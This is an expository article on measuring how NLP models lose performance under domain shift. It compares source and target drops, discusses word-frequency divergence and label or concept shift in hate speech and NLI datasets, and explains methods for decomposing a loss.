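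Calderon and colleagues illustrate the definitions with three invented domains, A, B and C. A model trained on A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 for both shifts. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and one trained on C scores 70 on C. The target drop is therefore 5 for the shift to B and −5 for the shift to C, where the model trained on A does better than the one trained on C. The table shows all six shifts in the example.

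| Shift | SS | ST | TT | IDD | SD | TD | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 10 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 20 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| B to C | 80 | 65 | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| B to A | 80 | 95 | 90 | −10 | −15 | −5 | No Challenge |
| C to A | 70 | 80 | 90 | −20 | −10 | 10 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 75 | 80 | −10 | −5 | 5 | Unobserved |

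The last column gives their names for the four combinations of signs. In the Classic scenario both drops are positive, so the model does worse on the target than on its source, and worse than a model trained on the target. In the Observed scenario only the source drop is positive. The researcher observes a loss, but training on the target would not have avoided it. In the Unobserved scenario only the target drop is positive. For example, moving from C to A raises the score from 70 to 80, which looks like success unless the researcher knows that a model trained on A would have scored 90. In the No Challenge scenario both drops are negative.

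A negative target drop is surprising because one would expect a model to do best after training on the kind of text it will face. Some cases are noise, but Calderon and colleagues also suggest a mechanism, which they illustrate with mathematics problems. Suppose the source has elementary problems and the target has graduate-level ones, including a few easy warm-ups. A model trained on the elementary problems can solve the warm-ups, while one trained on the graduate problems may learn nothing because they are too hard. That would be an Observed case. With the source and target swapped, a model that has learned to solve graduate problems should solve elementary ones easily, which gives No Challenge.

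If every domain serves as both source and target, SD and TD have the same average, because each domain's own score enters the total equally often as SS and as TT. In the invented example, both averages are 2.5. The averages differ when a researcher looks only at shifts to a harder domain. Over the three such shifts in the table, the average SD is 15 and the average TD is 1.7.

The target drop has a precedent in domain adaptation. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, describe "transfer loss" as the standard metric of that field. It is the target error of a model trained on the source minus that of a baseline trained on the target. The baseline was always a plain linear classifier, so a more capable model could reduce its transfer loss just by being more accurate overall. They also found the difference unsatisfactory for averaging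 over domains of unequal difficulty, so they added a ratio of the two errors. An error of 10% against a baseline of 5% and an error of 25% against a baseline of 20% both give a transfer loss of 5 points, but the ratios are 2 and 1.25.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues had already objected to the source drop on the same grounds as Calderon and colleagues. They also describe a large gap that was unrelated to transfer. They trained models on records of police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training models specifically on the worst-performing groups did not reduce the differences. They suspect that the records for those groups were noisier.

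### Seven tasks and 21 models

Calculating TT requires training data for every target, but many benchmarks supply only test data. Calderon and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of seven tasks with five or six domains each. Within a task, every domain has the same amount of training data, from 2,000 examples for aspect-based sentiment analysis to 50,000 for natural language inference. They also kept label proportions about equal across domains to limit label shift.

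Calderon and colleagues tested 21 models on more than 14,000 shifts, counting different training set-ups separately. Twelve were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on the source. The other nine were larger language models that were given at most a few source examples in the prompt, and these generally had smaller drops. The table gives results for fine-tuned T5-large on the three tasks that involve writing text (titles, summaries and questions) and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the other four.

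| Task | Origin of the domains | SS, average | Average drop | Worst SD | Worst TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment | SemEval 2014, 2015 and 2016, plus MAMS | 73.3 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews, plus an airline dataset | 95.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Natural language inference | Genres of MNLI | 89.3 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Writing titles for reviews | Categories of Amazon reviews | 66.5 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
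| Summarisation | Topics on Reddit | 62.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Question answering | Topics in SQuAD | 82.0 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing questions | Topics in SQuAD | 77.4 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

Aspect-based sentiment analysis means finding the things a review comments on, such as a laptop's screen, and deciding what the reviewer thinks of each. DeBERTa-large, another fine-tuned model, gave similar results, with average drops of 21.8 points on this task, 2.1 on ordinary sentiment and 0.4 on question answering. Scores for the writing tasks measure how close the output is in meaning to a reference text, so they are not comparable with scores for the other four tasks, which use F1.

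For fine-tuned models, the Classic scenario was the most common and accounted for more than half of the shifts in most tasks. Larger models scored higher, and their scores generally dropped less when the domain changed, especially in classification. More training data raised scores on both the source domain and other domains. In classification, more data didn't change the average drop but tended to reduce the worst drops, while in title generation and summarization it made the drops larger.

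The worst drops are much less stable than the averages. Average scores mostly settled after a few passes through the training data, but the lowest cross-domain score kept fluctuating. When Calderon and colleagues froze the model's token embeddings during fine-tuning, the worst target drop for RoBERTa-base on sentiment fell from 19.2 to 13.0, while the average in-domain score did not change. A worst case from a single training run therefore needs to be checked with a repeat run.

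The average drop can also hide large losses on individual shifts. In the main question-answering experiment, 20% of the questions in each domain had no answer in the passage. Calderon and colleagues then let this share vary between 5% and 40%, as it did in the original data. RoBERTa-large's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 and its worst target drop from 2.5 to 10.6. Domains with many unanswerable questions tend to be harder, and the average cancels losses from moving to a harder domain against gains from moving to an easier one. This cancellation doesn't help someone who plans to use a model on one particular domain.

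### Is the problem milder than researchers thought?

Calderon and colleagues argue that earlier work mistook the difficulty of the targets for a lack of robustness because it relied on challenge sets and the source drop. Their main evidence is that ST follows TT more closely than it follows SS, and that IDD explains much of the variation in SD. The next table gives the figures, averaged over the fine-tuned models. The correlations are rank correlations, from −1 to 1, and R² is the share of the variation in SD that IDD accounts for.

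| Task | Average drop | ST with SS | ST with TT | R² of IDD and SD | Divergence with SD | Divergence with TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment | 23.0 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Natural language inference | 2.7 | −0.28 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Writing titles | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Summarisation | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
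| Question answering | 0.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.75 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Writing questions | 0.2 | −0.28 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

ST follows TT more closely in all seven tasks, but the difference is small in the two tasks with the largest drops, and in aspect-based sentiment ST barely follows either. In the R² column, IDD likewise explains nearly all the variation in the source drop where there is almost no loss, but about a third or less where the losses are largest. This comparison between tasks is an interpretation of the tables in Calderon and colleagues' paper, not one they make themselves.

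Part of the link between IDD and SD is also arithmetic, because SS is a term in both. A proof in the paper's appendix makes it possible to see how much. Assume that SS and TT are independent and have the same variance, v. Then:

Cov(IDD, SD) = v + y

Cov(IDD, TD) = −v + y

where y = Cov(TT, ST) − Cov(SS, ST)

The quantity y is positive if ST follows TT more closely than it follows SS. If ST followed neither, y would be 0, but IDD would still be correlated with both drops. If ST also had variance v, R² would be 0.25 for each drop. By this rough yardstick, the value of 0.27 in aspect-based sentiment is about what the arithmetic alone would produce. At the other extreme, if ST always equalled TT, SD would equal IDD and R² would be 1. Calderon and colleagues warn that a high R² does not rule out a target drop, because a large but constant target drop would give the same value.

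They also prove that several of their findings are equivalent under these assumptions. If ST has a higher covariance with TT than with SS, then SD must vary more than TD, and IDD must be more closely tied to SD than to TD. These findings therefore count as a single piece of evidence for preferring TD, though still a reasonable one in the five tasks where ST clearly follows TT.

The make-up of the benchmark casts more doubt on the claim that the problem is mild. Five of the seven tasks each use slices of a single dataset, collected by the same procedure and, where people labelled the data, labelled under the same instructions. The other two combine separately made datasets, and they have the two largest average drops. This is again a reading of the tables, and it does not prove that combining datasets caused the losses, since aspect-based sentiment, one of the two, also has the least training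 data and a demanding form of scoring. Its domains also include MAMS, which its makers introduced as a "challenge dataset", although the benchmark was meant to avoid such sets.

Calderon and colleagues chose this design to study changes of topic and avoid shifts between datasets with different annotation guidelines. They expect losses to be more severe when several things change at once. Their results support a narrower conclusion than "milder than thought", namely that fine-tuned models usually lose little when the topic changes within a dataset. This fits the loss of about four points that Yuan and colleagues found on SQuAD Shifts. The results are much weaker evidence about the usual cross-source test, in which the source and target come from different makers. Since SD and TD have the same average over all pairs, switching to the target drop cannot by itself reduce the average loss.

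### Predicting the loss from word frequencies

Researchers have long hoped to predict the loss from the texts alone, without training a model for each pair of domains. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of two domains. If P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of word w in each, and M(w) is the average of the two, then:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log(Q(w)/M(w))

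The measure is 0 when the frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) studies translation between Bhili, Hindi and English. It uses the measure to compare textbooks, government text and news, and reports higher scores within a domain than across domains.

Calderon and colleagues calculated the divergence from the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out function words such as "the". In every task, the divergence predicts the target drop at least as well as it predicts the source drop (see the last two columns of the table above). The difference is large for ordinary sentiment, where the correlation is 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop, but there is almost no difference for aspect-based sentiment. In several other tasks, neither correlation is strong enough to be useful.

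They take this as another sign that the target drop is the better measure of robustness, but there is a simpler explanation. Divergence is the same from A to B as from B to A, whereas IDD changes sign, so the linear correlation between the two over all ordered pairs must be zero. IDD then acts as noise in the source drop and weakens its correlation with divergence whenever the source drop varies more than the target drop. This argument holds only approximately for the rank correlations in the table, but it makes the advantage of the target drop much less surprising.

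Divergence is also a poor predictor of which tasks will lose performance. It averages 0.32 for natural language inference and 0.30 for question answering, where fine-tuned models lose little, but 0.27 for aspect-based sentiment, where they lose 23 points. A change in vocabulary hurts a model only if the model relied on the words that changed.

More detailed measures of language have not solved this. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) measured 80 features, such as the use of pronouns and the passive voice, in four collections of human and AI-written text. It then looked for features whose change between collections correlated with a detector's accuracy. Several seemed to, but none remained significant for transfer between datasets after correcting for the number of features tested.

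### Losses in the two directions

Models often transfer well from A to B but badly from B to A, which a symmetric measure cannot predict. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They trained classifiers to recognise AI-written text from 30 features, including sentence length and variety of vocabulary, using data from two 2025 competitions. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, some of it written or altered to disguise its style. COLING covers more kinds of text, including scientific papers and peer reviews, and has about 26 times as many training examples.

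Pudasaini and colleagues published scores for every combination of training and test dataset, so readers can calculate the change in each direction. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, scored an F1 of 96.94 on PAN CLEF after training there, but only 67.23 on COLING. When trained on COLING, it seemed to lose nothing, scoring 78.53 on COLING and 78.56 on PAN CLEF.

| Classifier | SS | ST | TT | SD | TD |
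|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF to COLING | | | | | |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 29.71 | 11.30 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 20.96 | 5.39 |
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 20.75 | 0.20 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 18.95 | −1.03 |
| COLING to PAN CLEF | | | | | |
| XGBoost | 78.53 | 78.56 | 96.94 | −0.03 | 18.38 |
| Random forest | 80.25 | 79.95 | 95.82 | 0.30 | 15.87 |
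| Support vector machine | 76.79 | 78.05 | 97.34 | −1.26 | 19.29 |
| Logistic regression | 75.50 | 82.84 | 95.48 | −7.34 | 12.64 |

Pudasaini and colleagues offer two explanations for the asymmetry, which could both be true. COLING may be more varied and so produce more robust detectors, or it may be harder. The target drops support the second explanation more. Detectors trained on COLING score 13 to 19 points lower on PAN CLEF than the same classifiers trained on PAN CLEF, despite having far more training data. For three of the four classifiers, this is an Unobserved case. Detectors trained on PAN CLEF have large source drops, but two of them do about as well on COLING as the same classifiers trained on COLING.

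Researchers should also report the score of a constant answer next to SS, ST and TT, because neither drop corrects for a metric that gives a high score to a program with no skill. In the PAN CLEF development set, 2,312 of the 3,589 texts are AI-written, and the published error rates imply about the same share in the test set. A program that labelled every text as AI-written would have a precision of 64.4% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 78.4. XGBoost trained on COLING scores 78.56. It may not be labelling every text as AI-written, but its F1 is no evidence that it can tell the two kinds of text apart on PAN CLEF.

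The choice of source also matters, and some asymmetries can't be explained by a difference in difficulty alone. The detectors that Xia and colleagues trained were nearly perfect on their own datasets, so IDD was close to zero and the source and target drops were almost equal. Yet accuracy fell as low as 57% when detectors trained on scientific abstracts classified news, while detectors trained on reviews or on answers to questions did better on the same news. Chakraborty (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, found similar asymmetries between image datasets and warns that testing in only one direction can miss the harder one.

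### When the target has no training data

Researchers often can't calculate the target drop because there isn't enough labelled target text to train a model. They should at least report SS and ST separately, call the difference a source drop, and say that TT is unknown. Comparing several models on the same target also helps, since its difficulty is the same for all of them. Effective robustness, explained in a later section, builds on that idea.

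A researcher with a modest number of labelled target examples has better options. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues point out that a fair TT needs as much training data as the source model had, which was not feasible for any dataset in *WILDS*. Where they could, they replaced part of the source training data with target data, kept the total size the same, and tested on the rest of the target data. This keeps the test distribution fixed but may underestimate TT, because the model has to learn both domains at once. A researcher could also shrink the source training set to the size of the target training set and compare models trained on each, although the result might not hold for models trained on more data.

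The source drop is enough by itself when the source and target should be equally difficult. In one WILDS task, models complete Python code from many repositories, which Koh and colleagues divided at random between training and testing. Accuracy was 75.4% on new code from the training repositories and 67.9% on code from unseen repositories. Because so many repositories were assigned at random, there is little reason to think the unseen ones are harder. But two sentiment datasets chosen for their popularity may not be equally difficult.

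Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a method for cases with enough labelled target data to test a model but not to train one. Let P be the source distribution and Q the target, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss on input x in each. The method uses a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. It then divides the increase in loss into three parts:

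E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first part of the loss comes from the target having more of the hard examples that the source also contains. The second comes from a change in how inputs relate to labels, and the third from inputs that are rare or absent in the source. To estimate S, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and give the most weight to inputs it can't confidently assign to either.

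They demonstrated the method on census records and satellite images. Text would be harder, because a classifier can often tell two sources apart almost perfectly, as Arora and colleagues found for two kinds of film review. The estimates would then rest on the few examples that count as shared. Comparing the texts by a small set of features would increase the overlap, but the answer would depend on which features the researcher chose. The third part also does not equal the target drop, since unfamiliar examples may be hard even for a model trained on them.

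Sometimes the target has no labels. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tried to rank domains by how well a classifier would do on them. They used tweets from 15 American cities and reviews from 15 Amazon categories. A second model predicted whether each of the classifier's answers was right, and the share it predicted to be right was the estimate of the classifier's accuracy. Large language models in this second role ranked the domains better than a measure of drift did, and all rankings were more reliable when the true accuracies were far apart. The drift measure compared the wording of the labels, not the tweets or reviews, so the study did not test word-frequency divergence. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would only give ST and would not show whether training on the target would do any better.

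## When the labels change along with the text

The target drop accounts for the target dataset being harder, but it doesn't show whether the remaining drop in performance comes from covariate, label or concept shift. Under concept shift, a model loses points for applying the labeling rule it learned from the source dataset.

Two datasets for "the same task" usually differ in all three ways. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) notes that question-answering datasets vary in, among other things, the origin of the passages, the procedure for collecting questions, the interface and the pool of crowdworkers. Even human scores differ by 10 F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA. A drop in score between two such datasets combines the effects of all these differences, so the score alone doesn't show how much each one contributed.

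### A limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a target. Their result covers tasks with two labels. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target examples that a classifier h gets wrong, and let H be the set of classifiers that a learner can choose from. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, the bound is:

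ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The divergence d depends only on the texts. Two classifiers in H may disagree with each other at different rates on source text and target text, and d is twice the largest difference between those rates over all pairs in H. Researchers can approximate d without labels by training a classifier to distinguish source text from target text.

The last term does depend on the labels. It is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H can reach on the two datasets:

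λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that reaches this minimum. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target text. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source text by at most ½ d. They disagree on source text at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*), because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

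Suppose two datasets contain the same kinds of tweets, and a fifth of the tweets in each are crude insults that attack no particular group. One team labels these tweets as hate speech and the other does not. Any classifier that gets such a tweet right for one dataset gets it wrong for the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 0.20. If a classifier can label all the remaining tweets correctly, λ is exactly 0.20. A classifier that perfectly learns the source's labeling rule then has a source error of 0 and a target error of 0.20, even though the texts have not changed.

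In the same paper, Ben-David and colleagues give a simpler bound with a term for the difference between the two labelling rules, which they expect to be small in practice. Their motivating example is a spam filter that moves from one user to another, on the assumption that users mostly agree about what spam is. A similar assumption is reasonable for Amazon reviews of books and kitchen appliances, but much less so for two datasets whose makers wrote their own labelling guidelines. Researchers cannot detect a large λ by measuring the distance between texts, because estimating λ takes labels from both datasets.

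The bound is more useful for accounting for errors than for predicting them. A large neural network can often identify which dataset a text comes from, and could in principle apply a separate rule to each dataset. λ is then close to zero even if the labels conflict. But the divergence term rises to its maximum of 1, so the bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%.

### Hate speech

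Hate speech is probably the clearest case of a task whose definition changes between datasets. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of ten organisations and platforms. The United Nations definition covers offensive discourse that targets people for inherent characteristics, whereas the organisation Rights for Peace refers to inciting discrimination, hostility or violence. A post that calls immigrants lazy fits the first definition, but whether it fits the second is debatable.

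Dataset makers have not agreed on a definition of hate speech. Of the 135 datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), 41 have their own definition, 71 borrow one and 23 give none. The makers also collected texts in different ways, and some combined several methods. They searched for keywords for 73 of the datasets, took comments from pages likely to attract hate for 26, and followed particular users for 25. These choices affect which texts a dataset contains and what share of them is hateful.

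Wang and colleagues consider this variety of definitions unavoidable. They ask dataset creators to record the values and assumptions behind their definitions rather than adopt a single standard one. If they are right, a better model could not remove all of the performance loss when training on one hate speech dataset and testing on another.

Before running a cross-source test, researchers have to map the label sets onto each other, and this adds differences of its own. The difficult label is usually "offensive". A widely used dataset from 2017, known by the name of its first author, Davidson, sorts tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Three recent projects reduced it to two labels in three ways:

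- Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, counted offensive tweets as hate, which made 83% of the dataset hateful.
- Yuan and colleagues also merged the two labels for BOSS, but called the result "toxic" and discarded tweets until both classes were the same size.
- Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, counted an offensive tweet as hate if at least one annotator had called it hate speech, and removed the other offensive tweets. In their version, 52.6% of the test tweets are hateful.

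About 70% of the "hate" examples in the third version are tweets that most annotators considered offensive rather than hateful. Shubeli and colleagues used a different rule for HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab with three annotators per post and a similar choice of labels. They removed posts with an offensive majority and counted posts with no majority as not hateful. With three annotators and three labels, no majority means one vote for each label, so a HateXplain post with one vote for hate counts as not hateful, while one such vote can make a Davidson tweet hateful. The mapping, rather than the original annotators, created this small concept shift.

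Dang and colleagues acknowledge that merging hate, offence and abuse is a simplification that readers should keep in mind when comparing datasets. After their mapping, the share of texts labelled hateful ranges from 6% to 83% across 16 datasets. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) has a similar problem with MLMA, a dataset in English, French and Arabic whose labels do not match those of the paper's other dataset. The paper counts a text as offensive unless its only label is "normal". Under this rule, 88% of the English test texts and 73% of the Arabic ones count as offensive. The paper calls this imbalance the decisive variable for transfer between languages, so the mapping rule may have shaped its main result.

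### How much hate speech classifiers lose

Shubeli et al. and Girón et al. both report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It does not change when only the share of hateful texts changes, so it largely excludes the effect of label shift.

Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on one of three datasets (Davidson, HateXplain and HatEval, which covers hate against women and immigrants) and tested it on the other two. The average AUC over the six transfers was 0.672. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.874 from a prompt, without training on any of the three. The target labels were therefore fairly predictable from the text, and unfamiliar text or shortcuts learned from the source dataset probably explain much of BERT's poor result. But most of the borderline posts had been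 removed, including many on which two guidelines would conflict, so this test may understate concept shift.

Girón and colleagues trained models on HateXplain, on Measuring Hate Speech (comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit) and on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They also tested on ETHOS, a small set of social media comments, and on HateCheck, a challenge set. The table gives the AUC for BERT, then for Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google language model they trained on the same data. In-distribution scores are in bold.

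| Trained on | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech | Stormfront | ETHOS | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | **0.866, 0.915** | 0.666, 0.823 | 0.777, 0.831 | 0.711, 0.852 | 0.600, 0.950 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.707, 0.844 | **0.869, 0.913** | 0.797, 0.914 | 0.800, 0.891 | 0.663, 0.906 |
| Stormfront | 0.663, 0.835 | 0.601, 0.785 | **0.845, 0.950** | 0.737, 0.867 | 0.659, 0.962 |

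Across the six transfers among the first three datasets, BERT's average AUC is 0.70, compared with 0.86 in distribution. Its three in-distribution scores are nearly equal, so differences in difficulty between the datasets explain almost none of this drop. Gemma's average falls from 0.93 to 0.84, a little over half as much. If conflicting labels had caused all of BERT's loss, Gemma, a larger model trained on the same labels, should have lost about as much.

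Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much of what a model learns applies only to its source. Girón and colleagues had a language model, not trained on the labels, answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether the text targets a protected group, uses a slur or threatens harm. They then trained a decision tree, a short series of if-then rules, to turn the answers into the dataset's label. The tree can adapt to a dataset's labeling criteria, but it can't learn which words tend to go with which label.

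With HateXplain as the source and Mistral (7 billion parameters) as the language model, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.925 on HateXplain and the checklist gave 0.826. On the other four datasets, the checklist scored 0.02 or 0.03 higher than ordinary training. Ordinary training's 0.10 advantage on HateXplain could come from labelling habits that the checklist's ten questions don't capture, or from annotation artifacts, and this experiment can't separate the two.

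Ready-made detectors also perform unevenly across benchmarks. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and found an F1 of 85.3 on HateBenchSet, a set of machine-written texts, but 55.5 on Measuring Hate Speech. They suspect that imbalanced training data is the cause. Yet of four detectors, Detoxify ranked last on HateBenchSet, HateXplain and Davidson but first on Measuring Hate Speech. A harder benchmark would tend to lower every detector's score, so this reversal suggests that the benchmarks also use different thresholds for hate speech. Measuring Hate Speech in particular has continuous severity scores, so someone has to choose the cut-off.

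The most direct evidence of concept shift is a text that appears in two datasets with different labels. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), which combines hate speech datasets to train language models, deals with such conflicts when filtering exact duplicates and notes that conflicts between merely similar sentences are much harder to find. Counting exact duplicates with different labels takes very little effort and would be a sensible first check for any cross-source test, although many pairs of datasets will share too few texts for a reliable estimate.

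### Classes that disappear

Merging or losing a class also changes how difficult a test is. In natural language inference, for instance, researchers usually merge neutral and contradiction so that they can also use datasets with only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed".

Suppose a model labels 180 of 300 sentence pairs correctly, and half of its 120 errors confuse neutral with contradiction. Merging those two labels into "not entailed" turns those 60 errors into correct answers and raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, though neither the model nor the texts have changed. If the three original classes were the same size, a program that always answers "not entailed" would now score 67%.

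In the BOSS experiments, DocNLI, which consists of whole documents and has two labels like BioNLI, also looked easy. The model trained on MNLI scored 75.7% on it, almost as high as on BioNLI. Among the five three-label targets, the model scored higher than on these two only on SNLI, at 87.3%, and its scores on the others ranged from 36.2% to 63.4%. Yuan and colleagues ruled out two-label datasets as sources because a model trained on one could not distinguish neutral from contradiction. But they ranked two-label and three-label datasets together when choosing targets by difficulty, and rejected both BioNLI and DocNLI.

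The sentiment scores of the T5 model trained on Amazon reviews follow the same pattern when grouped by number of classes:

| Classes in the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two (positive, negative) | DSC 95.63, IMDb 92.69 |
| Three (with neutral) | Amazon 90.94, Yelp 89.25, SST 75.16, SemEval 49.90, DynaSent 47.38 |

Scores on both two-class datasets are higher than on the source, and scores on all the others are lower. A neutral class probably makes a test harder, since neutral texts lie between the other two classes and a model can confuse them with either. The neutral class, rather than differences in the text, may therefore explain some of why SST appears harder than IMDb. This is an inference, because Yuan and colleagues do not report scores by class.

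The missing class is unlikely to explain the whole gap. DSC also consists of Amazon reviews, so its difference from the source, only 4.7 points, is a rough estimate of how much the neutral class lowers the score. SST scores 17.5 points below IMDb. Yelp also counts against this explanation, because it has a neutral class and still scores 89.25.

The meaning of "neutral" may matter more than the number of classes. For both Amazon and Yelp, Yuan and colleagues kept reviews with one, three or five stars and treated three stars as neutral. In SST, each sentence has a sentiment score between 0 and 1, and they treated the middle fifth of that range as neutral. A three-star review often mixes praise with complaints, while a neutral sentence may express no opinion. If so, the model learned one meaning of "neutral" and was tested on another, which would be concept shift. Anyone with the model's predictions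 could check this by removing the neutral examples from SST and measuring how much of the gap to IMDb remains.

Toxicity detection may show a similar effect. The BOSS model trained on Civil Comments, a set of comments rated for toxicity, scored 85.0% on OLID, where the label is "offensive", but 74.4% on AbuseAnalyzer, where it is "hateful". Yet AbuseAnalyzer's texts are slightly more similar to Civil Comments than OLID's are, by Yuan and colleagues' measure. An insult can be toxic and offensive without being hateful, so the model may lose points on AbuseAnalyzer for flagging ordinary insults.

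Large label sets leave more room for odd decisions. To align CrossNER, a dataset for finding names, with another dataset, Yuan and colleagues mapped songs to "art" and albums to "product". This didn't affect their comparison of candidate datasets, which used a coarser scheme that put both under "miscellaneous". But with the finer labels, a model that labeled an album "art" would have been marked wrong only because of the mapping.

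### Changing only the text

The best way to isolate the effect of the text is to collect new test sets by the same procedure as the old one. Miller and colleagues did this for SQuAD when they made SQuAD Shifts. They selected passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews to match SQuAD's passage lengths. They then hired crowdworkers to write and answer questions, with the same interface, instructions, worker qualifications, time limits and inflation-adjusted hourly pay as for SQuAD.

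The new Wikipedia set is the control because neither the type of text nor the labelling rule should have changed. Any loss on it therefore comes from small differences in the procedure or from models tuned too closely to the old test set. Miller and colleagues tested over 100 models from the public SQuAD leaderboard. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others.

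| Source of passages | Average loss for models (F1) | Average loss for people (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The models lost little on the control, so the larger losses on Reddit and Amazon must come mainly from the change of text. People did about as well on Reddit and Amazon as on the new Wikipedia passages, which suggests that the new sets are not much harder in themselves. This comparison partly makes up for the lack of a target drop, which the researchers could not calculate because the new sets have no training data.

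The cause of the loss is less clear. Questions about Reddit and Amazon passages needed outside knowledge more than twice as often as questions in SQuAD. But differences in the type of reasoning explained almost none of the loss, and differences in answer type or sentence structure explained only a little. The questions also changed with the passages, because people ask different things about a product than about a historical event, so the experiment did not vary the passages alone.

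These losses are much larger than the four points that Yuan and colleagues found on SQuAD Shifts. Their version has 29,753 questions, exactly the total for the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon, so their figure is an average over these three sources. The earlier study found an average loss of 11.7 points over all models and 8.5 for BERT-large. Yuan and colleagues probably found a smaller loss because they used a better model. Their loss on Amazon reviews could still be larger than the four-point average.

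### Dividing up a loss after the fact

Researchers using existing datasets can't repeat the annotation, but they can try to divide the performance loss statistically. The formula of Cai and colleagues, given in the previous section, separates the effect of changes in the inputs (X) from the effect of changes in the relation between inputs and labels (Y given X). Researchers can calculate its three parts in six steps.

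1. Average the model's loss on held-back source examples and on target examples. The difference is what has to be explained.
2. Pool the inputs, without their labels, and note α, the share that comes from the target.
3. Train a second classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that input x comes from the target.
4. Give each source example the weight π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)] and each target example the weight (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)]. If the two samples are the same size, these weights are proportional to π and 1 − π, so an example counts most when it resembles the other dataset.
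5. Average the loss again with these weights, separately for the source and the target. The two results estimate the model's loss on the kind of input that both datasets share, first with the source's labels and then with the target's.
6. Subtract the four averages in order: source, weighted source, weighted target, target.

Suppose these four error rates are 10%, 12%, 25% and 30%, a total increase of 20 points. The decomposition attributes the first 2 points to the target having more of the hard inputs that both datasets contain, the next 13 to the change in Y given X, and the last 5 to inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

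To test the method on a drop in accuracy whose cause they controlled, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving out education. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in Y given X. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

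So a large middle part can mean that two teams of annotators followed different rules, or that the model lacks information that affects the label. In hate speech detection, for example, annotators might see the whole conversation while the classifier gets only one comment. The remedy would then be to give the classifier the conversation rather than rewrite the annotation guidelines.

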